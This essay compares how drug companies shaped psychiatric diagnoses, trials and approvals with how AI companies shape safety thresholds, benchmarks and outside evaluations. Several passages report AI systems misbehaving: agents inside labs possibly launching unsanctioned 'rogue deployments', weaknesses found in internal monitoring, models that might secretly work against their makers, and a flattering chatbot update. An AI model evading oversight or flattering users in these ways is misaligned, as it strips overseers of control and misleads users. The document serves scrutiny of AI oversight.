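### A wellness product or a medical device

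In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. They say it was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. US law mostly judges a chatbot by what its maker intends it to do rather than by what it does for its users.

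Under federal law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also leaves most low-risk wellness products alone. A company can therefore sell an app for stress without asking the agency, but it needs the FDA's permission to sell the same app as a treatment for an anxiety disorder.

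| | Wellness app | Device for a psychiatric disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | Helps you manage stress | Treats major depression |
| Evidence the FDA requires before sale | None | Usually clinical data that it works, plus software testing |
| Duty to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA | No | Yes |

Without the wellness category, the maker of a meditation timer might have to run a clinical trial, and people who cannot afford therapy would have fewer sources of comfort. But the category also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out whether their products treat illness. Woebot Health, which had spent years testing a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told *STAT* that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT had far more users in distress but did not have to meet those requirements, because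 OpenAI did not market it as a treatment.

FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency had not authorised any at that point. In January 2026 it revised its wellness guidance, but the main changes concerned wearable devices that measure things like blood pressure and did not settle what should happen when millions of people use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist. The day after the revision, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using a person's medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

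FDA oversight would not guarantee good monitoring after a sale. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for tracking problems in use. Such monitoring matters for chatbots because dependency can build over months, which a test of single answers before launch will not detect.

### What safety researchers study

Companies have published little research on these harms. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected generative AI papers from five leading companies and six US universities, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and false answers. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before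 release.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons not to publicise harm from products already on sale. Publishing records of how people use a chatbot could also expose its maker to lawsuits. But only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with the same subjects, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Academics may want to study these harms but be unable to because the companies hold the conversation records.

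The 4% figure has several limits. The sample ended in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. The researchers classified papers from their titles and abstracts, using keyword searches and an OpenAI model, so they could have missed work described in other terms. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, left out system cards, and could not count research that companies did not publish. A company might therefore study emotional reliance closely even if few or none of its papers in the sample address it.

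In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined whose harms the word "safety" covers, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

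Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva put each paper in a single category, defining ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper about a chatbot that gave Black patients worse advice would probably count as ethics, however dangerous the advice was. The 11% figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers neglect such harms altogether, and better evidence of how they divide the work. Most companies' safety frameworks also follow this narrower definition of safety, so a model that discriminates or deepens a user's delusions will not usually reach a threshold that could stop its release.

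## What the psychiatric and AI cases share, and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, a seller stood to gain from the category, measure or threshold used to judge its product. The table rates the evidence that commercial interests affected the outcome. "Strong" means that documents, data or a reanalysis show bias in the seller's favour. "Moderate" means that there is a credible admission or insider account, but no proof that money changed a decision. "Weak" means that there is little evidence beyond motive and opportunity.

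| Case | What was at stake | Route | Evidence of commercial influence | What pushed the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSM diagnoses | Category | Payments to panel members; advertising of new diagnoses | Weak for the wording, strong for the marketing | Clinical reasons; European regulators' doubts about PMDD; income caps |
| Study 329 | Measure | Added outcomes; recoded side effects; a hired writer | Strong | Objections from company staff; lawsuits; the FDA's reclassification |
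| Antidepressant approvals | Threshold, and the published measure of benefit | No limit on failed trials; selective publication | Strong for publication, weak for the approval standard | The FDA's access to failed trials; trial registration |
| Antipsychotic comparisons | Measure | Choice of doses, patients and emphasis | Strong for the overall pattern, weaker for any one cause | Rivals' own trials; the publicly funded CATIE trial |
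| Anthropic's policy | Threshold | The company rewrote its own rules | Moderate | Safeguards added without proof of danger; the training delay of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework | Category and threshold | The company rewrote its own rules; a competitor clause | Weak | Astra's Critical rating; paused training; a withdrawn release |
| Benchmarks and leaderboards | Measure | Private testing; a customised model; undisclosed funding | Strong for Meta's leaderboard score, weak for the choice of hazards | Rival researchers; independent retests |
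| ChatGPT and distress | Category and measure | User approval in training and launch decisions; company-written definitions | Moderate | Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update; outside clinicians; lawsuits |

The evidence is strongest where outsiders could compare a company's account with another record, such as the FDA's files, documents from a lawsuit or LMArena's published contests. It is weakest for categories, which small groups usually settle in private. A "weak" rating may therefore mean either that money had little effect or that outsiders could not see it.

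### Suicidal acts and signs of distress

The two cases are similar in how SmithKline Beecham and OpenAI counted people in danger. Each company wrote its own definitions, and different ones would have given different totals. Outsiders could not check either count without the company's records.

The two cases are similar but not equivalent in concealment. SmithKline Beecham used a term that hid suicidal acts from readers, whereas OpenAI named its category plainly and published an estimate that was unlikely to help its reputation. OpenAI's omissions, such as earlier rates of distress, are closer to what SmithKline Beecham did.

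Study 329 had a placebo group, whereas OpenAI's figures have no comparison group. After recoding the events in Study 329, the reanalysts could compare the rate among patients on Paxil (12%) with the rate among those on the placebo (2%).

### Many outcomes and many versions

SmithKline Beecham tested at least 27 outcomes, and Meta created the same statistical problem by testing at least 27 versions of a model. The matching number is a coincidence.

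SmithKline Beecham measured one drug, Paxil, in many ways, so choosing which outcomes to emphasise made the paper's results look better without changing the drug. Choosing the best of many AI models can improve the product as well as its score. New votes also correct that score later, whereas the 2001 paper stayed as it was.

Meta's Llama 4 launch was different, because the company advertised the score of a version that people could not download. In medicine, this would be like testing one formulation of a drug and selling another. A physician who has worked on clinical trials notes in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* that a changed drug needs new studies. The closest AI parallel to Study 329's added outcomes would be a company that ran dozens of benchmarks and chose which to advertise after seeing the scores. Readers of a launch announcement usually cannot tell whether a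 company has done this.

### The choice of rival

Drug comparisons and AI model comparisons are much alike in that the seller chooses the competitor and the conditions, such as the dose of risperidone or the number of attempts allowed at a mathematics problem.

However, an unfair comparison between AI models is much easier to expose than one between drugs. An outsider can often put the same questions to both models within days, whereas a trial like CATIE needs many patients and months of treatment. The evidence is also thinner for AI, because it consists of selected examples rather than a systematic count like the one for antipsychotics.

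### Approval standards and capability thresholds

In February 2026 the FDA and Anthropic each relaxed a well-known rule. The FDA began requiring one pivotal trial by default instead of two, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Both rules tied a consequence to a test result and left room for judgment.

Drug approval rules and AI safety frameworks start from opposite assumptions. A drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* stresses that this puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under a typical AI safety framework, a company may release a model with ordinary safeguards unless it finds a dangerous ability. A weak test therefore tends to hurt a drug company, because a drug that works may fail it, but can help an AI company by missing a dangerous ability.

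Suppose that *n* independent teams try to get a model's help with a weapon, and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With ten teams, *p* is 26%, so the test rules out very little. With 3,000 teams, it is 0.1%. The physician's essay proposes trials of about that size and estimates that each would cost $3 billion at $1 million per team. Such trials are unlikely at that price, but a company can instead treat uncertainty as danger, as Anthropic did with its biology threshold and OpenAI did at first with Astra.

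Drug approval also requires evidence of benefit, while capability thresholds concern only danger. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulators should assess both, because they can't weigh a risk against an unmeasured benefit. It concedes that this is harder for general-purpose AI, whose makers rarely make claims specific enough to test.

### Who can refuse a sale

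The FDA's greatest power is to keep a drug off the market. It also analyses companies' data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug, and insurers can decline to pay for it, whereas people can use ChatGPT without a prescription.

The FDA is not fully independent of the companies it regulates. Their fees help pay for its reviews, and the AI Now Institute calls the movement of staff between the agency and industry an endemic problem. The FDA's power also weakens once a drug is on sale.

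The contrast with AI became less sharp in 2026. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI, and by late July it was reportedly close to finishing a framework for evaluating models before release. The framework was supposed to be voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described it as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. If Conner is right, US officials may be able to hold back a model, but outsiders cannot compare their decisions with a public standard.

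California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). His argument resembles the companies' competitor clauses because it makes one country's caution depend on what other countries do.

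### Changing products and harm to bystanders

Paxil's active ingredient has not changed since the 1990s, so a 2015 reanalysis was still useful to doctors who prescribed it. AI companies replace their models every few months and may withdraw one before researchers finish a careful study of it, as OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But a company can repair a model, unlike a molecule, and OpenAI reversed the flattering update within days.

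The harms of psychiatric drugs fall mostly on the people who take them, while AI can harm people who never chose to use it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms the defendant rather than the court that bought it. Similarly, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. A trial that follows only users would miss such harms, and buyers have less reason to pay for protection against them.

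The physician's essay goes too far in suggesting that drugs have little or no history of harming non-customers. Overuse of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But the drugs in the psychiatric cases still differ greatly from AI in this respect.

### When danger is a selling point

SmithKline Beecham had no reason to advertise suicidal acts among its patients, but Astra's Critical rating helped OpenAI market the model, because the ability to find security flaws is valuable to defenders as well as criminals.

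AI companies have a reason to exaggerate some dangers, a reason drug companies rarely have. But when a danger rating brings expensive duties, AI companies have a reason to understate the danger, as in Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic.

Unlike an ability to hack, a tendency to cause distress or dependence doesn't make an AI product look impressive. Few people would choose a chatbot because it deepens its users' delusions. Drug companies' record of playing down side effects is therefore a better guide to how AI companies might handle these harms than to how they might handle hacking.

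### Industry ties in computing research

Three recent studies measured how closely computing research is tied to industry. Their figures are far apart, largely because the studies used different definitions of a tie.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledged in papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

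Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, downloaded almost 67,000 papers from the main archive for research on language technology, the field behind chatbots. They discarded papers with missing or unreadable data and sorted the authors' affiliations into industry and non-industry. In 2024, more than a third of papers had an author from a company. They counted every such paper as having a conflict of interest, even though the affiliation was printed on it. They took no position on whether the ties did any harm.

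*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The team searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, and counted those within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. About half of the papers had such a tie, but readers could find one in only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

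| Study | Papers | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Industry funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% (2018–2022) |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language technology, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media | An author's recent funding from, employment at or collaboration with one of four companies | 49% |

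The 49% figure counts some fairly weak ties, such as having recently written an unrelated paper with a Google employee. But the search missed many others. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Editors decide which research appears, so their ties could affect even work by independent authors. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of those papers disclosed it. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that only about one paper in five was free of industry ties from writing to publication. That estimate is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had let journals publish their names.

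Industry ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how the platforms work. Companies could have produced this pattern by steering attention towards users' choices and away from their products. But they may simply fund people who already study users' choices, and the data cannot show whether the funding or the research interest came first.

Undisclosed ties also appear in debates over AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises an article in which 17 researchers argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had company roles that the article did not list. The article later gained a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues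 compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, though they acknowledge that the people making these calls have varied views and motives.

None of this research tests whether industry-funded AI papers reach conclusions that favour their funders. Cochrane could test this for drugs because thousands of trials measure much the same thing, whether a product works. In computing, as among the DSM's authors, industry ties are common but their effect is unknown.

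### Whether safety pays

A company that sells dangerous products may lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke regulation. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that these risks give AI companies a reason to invest in safety even if they care only about profit. The incentive depends on customers being able to tell which products are safe.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) develops the argument in a mathematical model. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Mistakes, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money, and each further round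 of safety training prevents fewer of them than the last.

In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals. The supplier, however, may spend too little. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save five agencies $3 million each, or $15 million in total. If the supplier can recover only half of that through higher fees, it gets $7.5 million and does not invest.

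The model supports only part of the claim that safety pays. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model's main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. Spending on safety can also exceed the level that maximises profit and still be too low. The model also assumes that a safety failure costs the business that uses the AI, which is not true when the failure is flattery that users reward.

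Doctors wanted antipsychotics that caused fewer movement problems. This demand gave companies a reason to develop such drugs, but also a reason to compare their new drugs with excessive doses of haloperidol, which made the new drugs look safer. Companies in a competitive market gain from making their products look safe, and this improves safety only as far as buyers can check.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

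Some AI researchers cite the drug industry as a success. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not compete by cutting safety work. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie repeat the argument but also cite OxyContin, an opioid painkiller whose maker marketed it aggressively despite evidence that it was addictive.

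The psychiatric cases help reconcile these views. The FDA never approved Paxil for depressed teenagers, so its standard held where it had control. It did not control what journals published or which drugs doctors prescribed. Companies had more freedom to mislead in articles, comparisons and marketing than in applications for approval.

The physician's essay estimates that 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug goes to safety and quality, compared with a low single-digit percentage for AI. These figures are rough, and the drug figure includes failed products and trials that test whether a drug works. The gap is probably large, but much of the drug spending exists because regulators require it.

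### Rules that favour large companies

Strict rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. It also asks whether the licensing scheme Microsoft lobbied for would have increased scrutiny or favored established companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI also proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023.

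This objection makes companies' motives hard to judge. If a large company opposes a rule, critics can say it is protecting its profits, and if it supports the rule, they can say it wants to shut out rivals. Asking who would bear the cost of the rule is more useful. A rule that applies only to the largest developers, as California's does, gives them less of an advantage over start-ups than a licence that every developer needs.

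Looser rules have the opposite trade-off. Pivotal trials are expensive, so the FDA's one-trial default helps small companies most, but it makes it easier for any company to get approval for a drug that does not work.

### Changes that come from learning

People writing a threshold for the first time will probably get some of it wrong, as Anthropic did when it expected clear test results. A company that never revised its rules would be ignoring what it had learned.

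A rule's faults often appear when someone first has to apply it, which is also when it starts to cost money. Companies would therefore change their rules at much the same time whether they were honestly learning or responding to commercial pressure. The direction of the changes is more informative. Learning should sometimes make rules stricter, even at a company's expense, while commercial pressure should mostly loosen rules that are about to constrain the company. Anthropic's record fits both explanations. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and a sabotage category in 2026, but dropped the promise to pause as its models approached the higher thresholds.

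Letting outsiders object before a change takes effect also helps. The FDA invited public comments on its June 2026 draft, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can replace their policies whenever they choose. But the FDA did not always wait for comments, since Prasad and Makary announced the one-trial default four months before the agency issued that draft.

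## What reduced bias in drug trials, and what AI has so far

Most of medicine's safeguards against biased research apply to all drugs, so some of the best evidence about the safeguards comes from outside psychiatry. AI now has versions of several of them, but most work only if a company agrees to take part.

### Registering drug trials

When researchers register a trial, they publicly record its primary endpoint before enrolling patients. Readers can then check whether the published paper reports the same endpoint, and look for trials that never led to a paper. If Study 329 had had a public entry, readers could have seen that its four successful outcomes were not in the plan.

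In September 2004, three months after New York sued GSK over its Paxil trials, the editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials. The rule took effect in July 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose by 73%. The editors could enforce their rule because companies and academics both wanted to publish in their journals.

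*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register such trials, only two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers could still have presented those outcomes as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

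Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody knows how much, because other things also changed around 2000. Better routine care left less room for new drugs to help, and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. Very large trials also often fail. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials with an industry co-sponsor were no more likely to succeed than the others. Publicly funded researchers want positive results too, and registration also restrains them.

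A register does little good if nobody compares it with the published papers. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials that appeared in five leading journals in late 2015 and early 2016. Only nine reported their outcomes properly. Together, the other 58 left out hundreds of planned outcomes and added hundreds of new ones without saying so, even though the journals had promised to prevent this.

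Since 2007, US law has required researchers to register many trials and post the results, normally within a year of finishing. Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, cites a study in which 41% of trials had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, but it had issued only five notices of noncompliance by August 2024. Companies comply more often than universities. Fagan thinks many academics run out of money and staff before they post results, and he proposes paying them $3,000 to $5,000 to do it. He would keep the fines for companies with a commercial reason to hide a failure.

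Reporting has still improved in psychiatry. Turner's 2022 update found less selective publication for newer antidepressants, though it covered only four drugs.

### Registering AI evaluations

AI companies publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can reject a result because the test was not registered. Their safety frameworks partly substitute for registration by stating thresholds in advance, but a company can rewrite its framework before the next model.

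In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes that companies register their tests before deciding whether to release a model. They would state which harms they are testing for, how rare a harm the test should be able to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and what result would change their decision.

The rarity of the harm matters because a clean result can be strong evidence or almost worthless. Suppose a company wants to show that it has halved a model's rate of harmful answers from *p* to *p*/2. It tries *n* independent prompts and gets no harmful answers. The result favours the lower rate over the higher one by a factor of:

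((1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*))ⁿ

| Original rate of harmful answers | Strength of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed for 10-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. It can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. A company can work out this limit before it runs the test, so a registered plan would show whether a result with no failures could support the company's intended claim.

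Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence of a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. To know those percentages, the company has to test the same team on models it already knows to be acceptable or unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report doing this.

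Planning also matters for experiments that measure how much AI helps people, such as the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to test its biology threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments and warns researchers against analyses they did not plan in advance. It uses a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. It also advises researchers to keep the same version of the model throughout, since updating it would be like changing the drug during a drug trial.

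The main objection to registration is that testers often find the worst behaviour by following up on something unexpected. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a form of registration that allows this. Testers would record a plan before testing, explain any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. They would not need to publish the test questions, which companies could otherwise use for training.

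### Access to the raw data

The FDA can rerun a company's analysis from patients' records, but outside researchers have to rely on what companies, journals and regulators agree to share, as in the reanalysis of Study 329.

Researchers at Cochrane spent more than four years trying to get full reports on the flu drug Tamiflu. In 2014 they reported that it shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Governments had spent billions of dollars stockpiling it, partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications.

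Most reanalyses are less dramatic. In 2018 Florian Naudet and colleagues sought the data from 37 trials published in two journals that required data sharing. They obtained data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Reanalysis may therefore matter most in the rare cases where the original analysis is badly wrong, and as a deterrent to researchers who know that someone could check their work.

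AI companies began giving some outsiders much deeper access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

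The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact their own confidential information. They could also withdraw without any announcement, so readers would not have known if a company had left because it disliked what METR was finding, much as doctors did not know about unpublished antidepressant trials.

Deeper access has already exposed faults in OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access during development matters too, because testing finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

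Outsiders have also disagreed with a company about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In February, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge Claude Opus 4.6 against a similar threshold.

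Readers cannot check who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second outside opinion more valuable, but the redactions make one harder to get.

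### What disclosure of payments can do

Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust an author and lets researchers measure how common industry ties are, but it did not make those ties rarer among the DSM's authors.

Disclosure may even make advice worse in some settings. In an experiment Daylian Cain and colleagues reported in 2005, advisers inspected a jar of coins and suggested its value to people who had seen it only from a distance. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 on average, but about $24 when the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase. The advisers may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. But Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein later found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose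 it.

Readers also struggle to adjust for industry funding by the right amount. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of fictional drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even rigorous ones.

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, the US database of payments to doctors, so readers depend on what evaluators choose to disclose. METR states on its website that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. That should make it less dependent on any one company's money, but it still needs the companies' permission to access their models.

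METR was unusually frank in its report on the four companies, disclosing things that a list of payments would not have revealed. It wrote that its need for good relationships had affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it contested, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Such a list would also leave out money that an evaluator might receive in the future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down and is now one of its evaluators. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but other evaluators might be tempted to please a company that could buy them.

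### Who pays and who chooses

Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they cannot pick a lenient reviewer. CATIE went further by using public money for the trial itself. Since 2005, Italy has charged drug companies 5% of their spending on promotion and used the money for independent research.

Some of the strongest evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from outside medicine. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these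 changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

AI companies usually choose their evaluators, and often pay them. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture has the staff and experience to expand quickly, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust AI products.

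Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of AI auditors who would examine a whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. They define four levels of assurance, and the best current assessments reach the lowest. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

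Under a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, companies would no longer choose their evaluators. They would have to pay fees into a shared fund, and its administrator would select and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. The proposal is based on the US board that oversees financial auditors and is funded by mandatory fees from public companies.

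| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Companies, through legal fees, and taxpayers | The FDA uses its own staff | The FDA |
| Test that an AI company commissions | The company | The company | Largely the company |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR has its own funders; Anthropic provides access, equipment and workspace | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can redact confidential information |
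| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Probably the company at first | The company, within limits on shopping around | Public summary or redacted report; full report to the board and sometimes regulators |
| Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Companies, through compulsory fees | The fund's administrator | A public statement every time; full report to the company and an oversight body |

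Both proposals come from people with interests of their own. Miles Brundage leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI. Kalkar and her co-authors also work for evaluation organisations, which a compulsory fund could one day pay. Nobody has tried either proposal in full, so the evidence for them comes from other industries.

Some laws are moving in this direction. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited annually from 2028 by outside auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent". The law does not name a body to decide which auditors qualify. California will approve evaluators that meet its standards, but does not require developers to hire them.

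The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a general duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for serious risks and must give those evaluators adequate access. A company can skip the independent assessment if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. If evaluators remain scarce, companies could use the second exception often.

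### The dispute over publishing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that during the negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

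Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun work and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, and it required extensive ones in METR's November report.

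Anthropic has partly kept Amodei's promise. METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, so the company did not control what METR concluded. But readers who cannot see most of the key evidence have to trust METR's conclusion.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

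Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by misinformed employees, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that may exist only in its employees' memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

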